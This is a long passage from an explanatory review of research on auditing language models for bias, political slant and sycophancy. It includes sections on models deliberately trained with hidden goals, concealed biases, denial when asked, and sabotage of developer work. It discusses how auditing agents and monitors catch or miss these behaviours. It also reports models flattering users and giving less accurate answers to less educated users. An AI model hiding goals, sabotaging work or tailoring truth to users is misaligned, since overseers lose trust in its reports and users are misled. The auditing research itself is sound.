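Researchers can also ask the public which differences matter. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents 506 cases based on everyday activities, from ordering lunch to caring for a sick child. The researchers, rather than the crowd, found these cases by having GPT-5.4 write scenarios with two reasonable options and then choose between them while playing characters of different races, genders or political views. They kept the scenarios in which choices differed significantly between groups.

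In one scenario, a character could reserve a childcare place through an online portal or by texting the provider. Across 20 such scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. This is evidence of how a model portrays people, which matters if it makes choices on a user's behalf, but it doesn't show that the model gives Native American and Pacific Islander users worse answers.

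Some of the 506 cases are probably false alarms. If a scenario showed no significant difference, the model could write up to three replacements, and the researchers did not correct for the extra attempts. With four attempts at the 5% level, a pairing of activity and group type with no real difference would still produce a significant result about 19% of the time. The researchers tried 804 pairings, so chance could account for up to about 150 cases.

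A crowd of 500 people decided which cases most deserved a review. In 8,010 comparisons covering 306 of the cases, they gave priority to health and other high-stakes subjects, and to cases where every member of a group made the same choice, and less weight to the size of the gap. But people sometimes overlooked stereotypes they believed. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren on meeting a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Alexander and colleagues therefore found that people can explain why a small difference is insulting, but may give too little attention to a bias that matches common assumptions.

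### Planting a bias to test the search

An auditor who finds some biases doesn't know how many others the system has. Researchers estimate how much a search misses by planting a bias or a hidden aim in a model and seeing whether auditors find it.

Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour certain loan applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. Their program found 34 of 40 planted biases. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the concept as one the model had cited. But the researchers had instructed the model to "always" approve or reject the applicants concerned, a far stronger bias than the natural ones of a few points. They also chose the planted biases from concepts that the program had already proposed, so the test provides little evidence about how often the program would fail to propose the right concept.

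Auditors do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what to look for. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent investigated a model with a hidden goal. It could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single run found the goal 13% of the time, and runs often failed because the agent fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. When Bloom was given a description of each behaviour, it could distinguish the altered model from the original in nine cases out of ten.

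*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours and to deny it when asked. Several behaviours were conditional. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. This criterion is generous, because a real auditor would have to find out which guess was right.

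| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including setting the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat and 50 conversations collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

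The three most successful tools used a helper model to generate many varied prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, so variety seems to have been essential. The tool that made the audited model write users' messages was especially good at exposing the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. That model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a trigger to test. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did with ordinary chat. Most chat products don't let users make the model write the user's side of the conversation, so an outside auditor may not be able to use this method.

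Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A newer agent might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but newer models might also be harder to audit.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person and an agent working together. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work while mostly behaving normally elsewhere, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The agent, Petri, produced about 2,100 conversations per model. A researcher at Anthropic had two hours to review the results and correctly identified all five models.

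Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had usually flagged individual conversations in which the other two sabotaged work, but these had little effect on an average over thousands. The researcher found those two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so a model that hid its behaviour would probably be harder to catch.

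### When a search finds nothing

If a search would detect a bias with probability s, and never raises a false alarm, then a search that finds nothing changes the probability of a bias to

P(bias | nothing found) = P(bias) × (1 − s) / (1 − s × P(bias))

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a product has a serious conditional bias. If the search has a 58% success rate, like the best tool in the AuditBench test, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 15%. If the success rate is 22%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 25%.

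Nobody knows the right value of s for a real product. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental biases, because the narrow training that creates planted behaviours leaves recognisable traces. Auditors can get a better estimate by planting the kind of bias they are worried about. For the housing assistant, an auditor who controls a test copy could instruct it to leave out the right to appeal in a fifth of answers to tenants who write in dialect, then see how often the search finds this bias.

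An auditor who reports finding nothing should list the conditions tested and give the smallest gap the search could reliably detect. In the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, that gap was about 4 to 5 percentage points at typical sample sizes. The search could easily miss a bias of 3.4 points, which was the average size of the biases it found.

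## Do answers change with the user's political views?

A chatbot can be politically biased in two ways that people often confuse. It may treat opposing positions differently, for example by writing a persuasive essay for one party's health policy and a weak one for the other's. It may also answer the same question differently depending on the user's politics.

A model can favour one political position, tailor its answers to each user's views, or do both. A model that tells everyone taxes should rise favours one position but treats all users alike. A model that tells left-wing users taxes should rise and right-wing users they should fall may look balanced on average, though neither group gets a balanced answer.

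An auditor can test whether a system favors one political position by changing the position in the request while keeping the user the same. Testing whether the system responds to the user's own politics requires asking the same question as different users. The two effects are hard to separate completely because someone who asks for an essay defending a Republican policy is more likely to be a Republican.

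### Paired Prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents an automated test of the first kind, called Paired Prompts. It gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades each pair of answers for what Anthropic calls even-handedness, meaning whether they are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

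The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The differences among the top four are too small to matter, particularly since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

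The scores depend on the judge. As judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas people agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. But much of the models' agreement could be due to chance. The six models tested were even-handed in about 90% of pairs on average, and two judges who each gave that verdict at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

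The even-handedness score also doesn't measure which side a model favours. A model that favoured the left in all its uneven pairs would score the same as one that favoured each side in half of them.

A high overall score can hide a bias that appears only in certain tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came on two tasks, writing funny stories that argue a political position and persuading the user. The 3.4-point rise equals about 46 of the test's pairs. If those two tasks made up two ninths of the test, or 300 pairs, even-handedness on them rose by about 15 points. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

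The test covers mainly US politics and gives every topic equal weight. Each prompt is a single short message, so the test can't detect a slant that develops over a conversation.

### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, varies the wording of about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI used the same method to estimate political bias in real traffic.

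The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions increased bias the most. When bias appeared, the model usually gave its own opinion, covered one side or amplified the user's slant. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones.

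That last result is hard to interpret because nobody can ensure that two angry questions are equally angry. A question about dying children and one about an invasion also differ in content, so they do not form a counterfactual pair. A charged question reveals the user's opinion, so a one-sided answer might reflect either the model's usual slant or agreement with the user, and the evaluation does not separate the two.

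### Companies that grade themselves

Developers have a financial interest in good scores. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, wrote the test that measures this and uses Claude to grade the answers. If the training and the grading rely on the same mistaken idea of fairness, Claude could score well without being fair.

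Anthropic replies that anyone can check its work. It has published the prompts and the judge's instructions, tried a competitor's model as the judge, and reported slightly higher scores for two competitors than for itself. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and says that three outside organisations are helping with a broader review of how its models handle free expression and politics.

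This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic misreports its results, but it does not show that the test measures the right thing. Developers can also train their models for a public test. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results. OpenAI's post includes definitions, sample questions and simplified instructions for the judge. An outsider could use these to build a similar test, but not to reproduce OpenAI's scores.

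### Two outside tests that disagree

Outside tests avoid this conflict of interest, but two from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI's models. The Washington Post gave six models more than two dozen political questions written by university researchers, and a reporter noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that OpenAI's model was the most one-sided. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model as GPT-5.5.

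In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, studied Sweden's 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing the request, producing 148,302 prompts across six models. OpenAI's model was the most neutral.

| | Schaul | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
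| Country and language | United States, English | Sweden, Swedish |
| Task | Answer a political question | Write an essay, speech, social media post or other text |
| Maximum length | 30 words | 1,024 tokens |
| What the test counted | Left-leaning and right-leaning arguments | Support for or opposition to a proposal |
| Who classified the answers | A reporter | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Result for OpenAI's model | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Mostly balanced texts on 77 of 107 proposals |

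The word limit may explain part of the difference, since it is hard to present two sides in 30 words. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to add context. But Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. Repeating the Post's questions with a higher word limit would show how much the limit matters. The two teams may also have tested different OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the Post's one-sided answers.

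To check for random variation, the Post sent each question five times and had another model classify the answers. The model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the balance of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though two dozen questions cover only a small part of politics.

The Swedish study mainly concludes that the models do not clearly favour any party. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because the models tended to support whatever proposal they received. The paper's example of a "neutral" request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when the framing was neutral. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 for introducing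 a third legal gender and 0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals point in opposite political directions, so supporting both moves a model's measured position towards the middle.

The measure of distance from each party has a similar problem. If b_i is a model's average position on proposal i and p_i is a party's, the distance is the average of

|b_i − p_i|

over 97 proposals. Parties could score −2, −1, 1 or 2, but never 0. A perfectly neutral model would have b_i = 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would be the average of |p_i|, the strength of that party's opinions. It would appear closest to the party with the mildest opinions, even if it agreed with nobody. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

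The comparisons between models are more informative, because each model received the same prompts. Grok's answers averaged 1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models' answers averaged −0.03. Grok's answers were also more favourable to deporting dual citizens and banning burqas in public. However, the researchers had not finished checking Gemini's classifications against human ratings.

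A third method produced a different result. When researchers gave popular chatbots a candidate-matching quiz from the 2022 Danish election, the chatbots favoured certain parties in the centre or to its left, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). A quiz forces a model to choose one position, whereas a model helping someone write can present several. So a claim about whether a chatbot leans left is incomplete without the country, the task and the scoring method.

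None of the three tests examined how answers change with the user. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) says the researchers plan to study the effect of a user's history next. Answers in people's own accounts may differ from all of these results.

### When the user names a party

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions the same and changed who was asking. They collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and two sets by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation.

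Pew's surveys record how Democrats and Republicans answered, so the researchers could measure which group a model's answer was closer to. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer yes to a question. A model that answers yes is 0.2 from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, so its answer counts as closer to the Democrats. For questions with several ordered options, the researchers used a more general version of this distance.

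In the main test, models answered the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most. Some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| How the user introduced themselves | Share of answers closer to Democrats, across the six models |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

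The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half, while GPT-4o only moved closer to the middle. Introducing the user as a university researcher auditing AI changed the share by no more than 5 points.

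These shifts are too large and consistent to be random variation. The researchers sent the 500 questions three more times with each political introduction and without one, then once at temperature zero. Every model still moved further right with the conservative introduction than left with the progressive one.

A greater concern is that a model could read the wording "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, rather than as a description of the user. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect, but they do not think it explains all of it.

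### How lopsided is the shift?

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one, based on an average movement of 0.081 towards Republican answers and 0.010 towards Democratic answers. The ratio depends heavily on the measure used. By share of answers, the shifts were 28 to 62 points rightward and 10 to 17 points leftward, or roughly three to one. When the researchers averaged the original run with the three repeats, the 0.010 leftward movement fell to 0.000, so no meaningful ratio can be calculated.

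There is also a ceiling effect, because a model that already gives Democratic answers to three quarters of the questions can't move much further left. As a fraction of the possible change, the two shifts are about equal. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive introduction raised the share of Democratic answers from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the possible increase. The conservative introduction lowered it to 28.5%, which is 61% of the possible decrease.

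The asymmetry is smaller when measured in odds. The conservative introduction divided the odds of a Democratic answer by about 7, while the progressive one multiplied them by about 3. On a logarithmic scale, the rightward shift is a little under twice as large as the leftward one. The ceiling therefore explains much of the asymmetry, and may explain all of it.

The researchers discuss the ceiling but think their results also show that the models accommodate the user. Models that started further left moved further right for the conservative user (r = 0.80) and less far left for the progressive user (r = −0.79). The researchers argue that a model with firm left-wing views should resist a conservative cue, not respond more strongly to it.

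However, a ceiling would produce the same correlations whatever the cause. Suppose the conservative introduction reduced every model's share to 30%. A model that started at 77% would move 47 points and one that started at 70% would move 40, so the size of the shift would correlate perfectly with the starting share. There are also only six models, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The large rightward shifts are better evidence that the models do not resist conservative users.

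These results can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that charged liberal questions produce the most slanted answers. Suppose a model's usual answer scores −2 on a left–right scale where 0 is neutral. A liberal cue moves it to −3 and a conservative cue moves it to 1. The conservative cue causes a larger change, but the liberal user's answer is further from neutral.

### Does the model think the auditor is a liberal?

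Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that models lean left in ordinary audits partly because they infer that the auditor wants left-leaning answers. To test this, they asked the models to pick the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear", and then to give their own. When the person gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one the person wanted 75% of the time. This rose to 87% when the person was introduced as a progressive Democrat and fell to 19% when the person was introduced as a conservative Republican.

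The 75% figure fits the researchers' theory, but it could also arise because a model inclined to give the Democratic answer assumes that the user wants that answer. The researchers also warn that a model's account of what it expects may not reflect how it produces an answer.

Two of their other results fit the theory less well. When models described the person likely to be asking, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. But on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed that person at 3.9 on average, close to the middle. If models leaned this way mainly to please a researcher, the lean should also shrink when someone else asks. But on the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the user as a retiree or an ordinary American moved answers only about 0.03 further from Democrats, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican.

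The study is therefore strong evidence that models adapt to a user who names a party, but it only weakly supports the idea that their usual political lean comes from adapting to the auditor. Its practical advice holds either way, because auditors who test only one kind of asker can't predict the answers other users will get.

### A label and an opinion have different effects

A user can reveal a political identity without expressing an opinion on the subject. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two cues separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events, each containing evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine US political groups, some included a first-person opinion, and some did both. Three models acted as judges and scored the answers from −10 (far left)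 to 10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted towards the views they would predict for the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The most sensitive models moved by up to 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. These shifts differ by far less than eightfold, as we would expect if the ceiling explains much of Törnberg and Schimmel's result. The models and prompts were different, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

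Models that responded strongly to a user's political identity often responded weakly to a stated opinion. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B's shifts for right-wing and left-wing users was 4.6 points with an identity and 10.3 with an opinion. Kimi K2.5's gap was 15.8 points with an identity and −5.2 with an opinion, which means it moved away from the opinion the user had stated. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's large response to identity.

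Even when a user from a group called Committed Conservatives expressed a left-wing opinion, answers from Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b moved almost 7 points to the right, matching the group label rather than the user's stated opinion.

Users may find the effect of an identity hard to notice because an answer can shift politically without an obvious omission. The judges found that answers left out one side's facts 9% of the time when the prompt included no information about the user, 20% when it included an identity and 28% when it included an opinion.

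The effect of identity is probably smaller in most chats than in this experiment. The description of the user summarised a whole group's politics, and the prompt told the model to give an opinion without mentioning the user's identity. Few people introduce themselves this way, and many reveal their views only over several messages. The judges are another weakness, since their scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings on 100 answers to users who had revealed both an identity and an opinion.

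### Worse answers for some users

Opinion questions rarely have a correct answer, so a change in slant doesn't show that anyone received worse information. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, 2024) instead used questions with known answers. The researchers placed a short user biography before questions about science and common misconceptions, and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

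GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B tended to be less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus also refused about 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with under 4% when the prompt included no user biography. Adapting to users' values could not justify these differences, because the correct answers were the same for everyone.

All three models are now old, and later studies of related questions have had mixed results. OpenAI's study of names found no significant differences in answer quality, and Eren and Barron found that no group consistently received worse code. But Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect often changed the advice a model gave. None of these studies replicates the 2024 experiment, because a name reveals little about someone's education, and writing code and giving personal advice are different tasks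 from answering factual questions. Researchers could replicate the experiment directly by sending the original questions and biographies to current models. This would be cheap because a computer could score most of the answers.

### Service or bias?

Adapting to a user's politics can be useful. A Republican candidate who asks for a campaign speech wants it to argue for Republican positions, and someone who asks how a carbon tax would affect conservative priorities wants an answer about those priorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible, and that the solution was to let users personalise it because people disagree about what "neutral" means. Anthropic lets customers who use its developer interface configure Claude to reflect their own values.

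A user who mentions voting Republican has not asked for Republican answers. Fu and colleagues call the model's guess about such a user a stereotype, even when it is accurate for the group, because it may be wrong about the individual. And if a model recommends a policy to every Democrat and opposes it to every Republican, its recommendation depends only on the user's party and is no evidence that the policy is good or bad.

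It isn't clear that people want this kind of agreement either. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who wrote the questions the Post used, had earlier asked 10,000 Americans to rate answers from older models. According to Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. But in the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, people tended to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. People may want balance when they judge political answers in a survey, but reward agreement in an ordinary chat.

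Even if a model gave everyone the same answer, someone would still have to decide what that answer should be. In the Post's test, Gemini argued both for and against the United States conquering territory for its resources, while no other model argued in favour. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values that matter, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. *IssueBench* (2025), the collection of prompts that the Swedish researchers adapted, also notes that on some issues we would want a model to take a consistent stance.

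OpenAI proposes that a model may match the user's tone but must keep its reasoning, coverage and facts neutral. If a farmer who votes Republican and a city commuter who votes Democrat both ask whether a carbon tax reduces emissions, the model could use tractors as an example for the farmer and trains for the commuter. It should still give both the same estimate of the effect and the same main objections.

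An auditor could test this rule by changing only the user's party and asking a judge to list the facts, arguments and recommendations in each answer. The rule is harder to apply when a user asks for the model's own view, because there may be no facts that both answers have to include. Törnberg and Schimmel mostly asked for the model's view, so their results show that models give inconsistent opinions to different users, but not that they give different facts.

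## Does bias grow over a long conversation?

In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, users stated their politics in the first sentence. In an ordinary chat, the same information may come out gradually over dozens of messages. Several papers report that bias builds up over a conversation, though a longer conversation also contains more answers that could be biased, and in some tests the questions become more leading. The evidence so far suggests that earlier messages change a model's answers and that much of the change comes early.

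### How earlier messages affect later answers

Each time the user sends a message, the product passes the language model the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, because the model keeps no memory of the chat between messages. The model then continues the text, so anything in it that either side wrote earlier can affect the next answer.

Over a long conversation, the model can work out who the user is even if the user never says, because cues too weak to matter in one message may become clear over many. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two models two weeks of each participant's queries, on subjects such as coursework, food and travel, and asked the models to guess that person's politics. Participants found GPT 4.1 Mini's description of them somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

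The model also reads its own earlier answers and may build on them. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model described Jewish people as having a rich history and a strong community. When asked which of several factors might cause greed, it picked one. By the end, it agreed that Jewish people may be more susceptible to greed and gave the harmless traits from its first answer as the reason.

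### Why nobody can replay a conversation

Counterfactual pairs work for single messages but not for whole conversations. Suppose two tenants ask the housing assistant about an eviction notice, one in standard English and one in dialect. The assistant tells the first about the right to appeal, so she asks how to appeal. It doesn't tell the second, so he asks how soon he has to move out. If the assistant's answers to their fifth messages differ, the cause could be the dialect, the different questions they have asked, or both. The auditor could make the second tenant ask how to appeal, but his question would make little sense because nobody has mentioned an appeal.

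The auditor therefore has to choose between testing whether the model would treat two users differently after exactly the same conversation and testing whether two users who start with the same problem end up with equally good help. A model could pass the first test even though the second tenant never learns about his right to appeal.

Real users also change over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships for five days with a chatbot that either had or lacked personal information about them. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. The trial measured people's attitudes and behaviour, not bias in the answers. But if people write differently once they feel closer to a chatbot, its answers may change for that reason alone.

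Researchers have used three designs, which hold different parts of the conversation fixed:

| Design | What stays the same | What can vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted history | The user's messages | The model's answers | Later messages ignore what the model said |
| Simulated user | The instructions for playing the user | Both sides of the conversation | A difference may come from the simulated user |
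| Recorded history | Both sides of a past conversation | The answer to a new question at the end | Another model may have written the earlier answers |

### Scripts that become more leading

FairMT-Bench tests whether a model endorses a stereotype or hateful view, using 10,195 scripts of five user messages each. The scripts cover six tasks, such as resisting a user who keeps rejecting the model's answer. Fan and colleagues ran them on six models from 2024 or earlier and used GPT-4 to judge the final answer. Averaged across the tasks, the share of final answers that endorsed a stereotype ranged from 11% for Gemma 7B to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B.

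To measure the effect of the conversation, the researchers also sent the last message of each script on its own. Five of the six models gave biased answers more often with the full conversation. The difference was typically 5 to 10 percentage points for stereotypes and around 10 for hateful content. Gemma's rate was lower with the full conversation, mainly because of a drop of about 80 points on one task.

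For some tasks, this is a poor comparison. One script about women ends with the question of whether "they are more likely to be subservient". Without the earlier messages, "they" has no clear referent, so the model has little opportunity to endorse a stereotype about women. A fairer baseline would replace "they" with "women". The paper's detailed table of single-message results also appears to be mislabelled, because the rates under "Toxicity" nearly match the stereotype rates the paper reports elsewhere for full conversations. Readers therefore can't use it to check the size of the increase.

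Fan and colleagues also scored each answer in the conversation and found that bias generally rose with each turn, often with a jump at the end. The rate per answer did increase, but the messages also became more leading as the conversation went on, so their wording could account for the entire increase. For example, the script about women begins by asking what is distinctive about them and only later suggests that they are subservient.

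Results from one task suggest that wording matters a great deal. The bias rate peaked at the third message, which gently invited the models to link a group with a description of wrongdoing. Later messages made the accusation more directly, and the models began to refuse. If conversation length alone drove the bias, the rate should have kept rising.

The judge, GPT-4, is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample, but on the task that used jailbreak techniques, people found bias in only 40% of the answers it flagged.

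Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, also report that bias rises with each turn. They tested their method on two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. They relied largely on FairMT-Bench, so their result has the same problem and isn't independent evidence that length causes bias.

### More answers mean more chances

Some studies instead report how often a conversation contains at least one biased answer. This figure can't fall as the conversation continues. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being biased, the chance of at least one biased answer in ten is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, although the tenth answer is no more likely to be biased than the first. If the chance per answer fell steadily from 3% to 1%, the result would also be about 18%. A cumulative score therefore can't show whether the chance of a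 biased answer is rising, falling or staying the same.

Cumulative scores also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of fair answers, about 18% of ten-answer conversations will appear to contain bias even if the model has none.

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rate. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a stereotype, such as "Women are emotional", and had it play a user who raises related subjects without stating the stereotype. It read the tested model's previous answers before writing each new message. They tested six models in conversations based on 240 stereotypes, and GPT-4o-mini also judged every answer.

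The share of answers that were biased went up and down over ten turns without a clear trend. The share of conversations with at least one biased answer kept rising, and between 8% and 11% of conversations, depending on the model, had their first biased answer in turns six to ten. Models seldom gave several biased answers in a row, and in 5% to 10% of conversations bias returned after an unbiased answer. If a model built on each biased answer it gave, we would expect longer runs.

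Hida and colleagues also asked each model directly about the stereotypes in a single message. They suggest that such tests underestimate bias, because the rates were lower than in the conversations. But they compared one answer with the chance of at least one biased answer in five. The third column below shows what five independent answers would produce if each had the same chance of bias as the single answer:

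| Model | One direct question | Expected at least once in five answers | Found at least once in five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3% | 16% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.9% | 50% | 18% |

For Llama, the extra chances are enough to explain the whole difference. Gemma's rate in conversation was slightly higher than expected, and Qwen's was far lower. This is only a rough check, because the direct questions differed from those in the conversations and answers in the same conversation aren't independent. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think longer conversations made each answer more biased.

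The study could have missed a moderate increase. If 4% of first answers are biased, an auditor would need about 550 conversations to reliably detect a doubling by the tenth answer, using the earlier formula for comparing two rates. Hida and colleagues had 240 for each combination of model and instructions to the simulated user, although analyzing all ten turns together gives more information than comparing two. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 79% of 125 answers, and errors at that rate could hide a trend.

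A user who asks fifty questions is more likely to receive a biased answer than one who asks a single question, whether or not the rate of biased answers changes during the conversation. But a developer would need to fix the bias in individual answers, because shortening conversations would only spread the same biased answers over more conversations.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues used recorded conversations to study sycophancy. For about two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent their everyday queries to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries. The researchers then placed each student's history before new questions and compared the answers with those a model gave without any history.

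The first set of questions asked for personal advice. The researchers adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the community had decided they had. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

Besides the full history, the researchers tested a memory profile, which is a summary of what the conversations revealed about the user. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

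| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 30% to roughly 75%. The increase is too large to dismiss as random variation, but it isn't clear that the information in the profile caused it. The prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Giving models the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the two effects. Commercial products may also build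 and use memory differently from the study.

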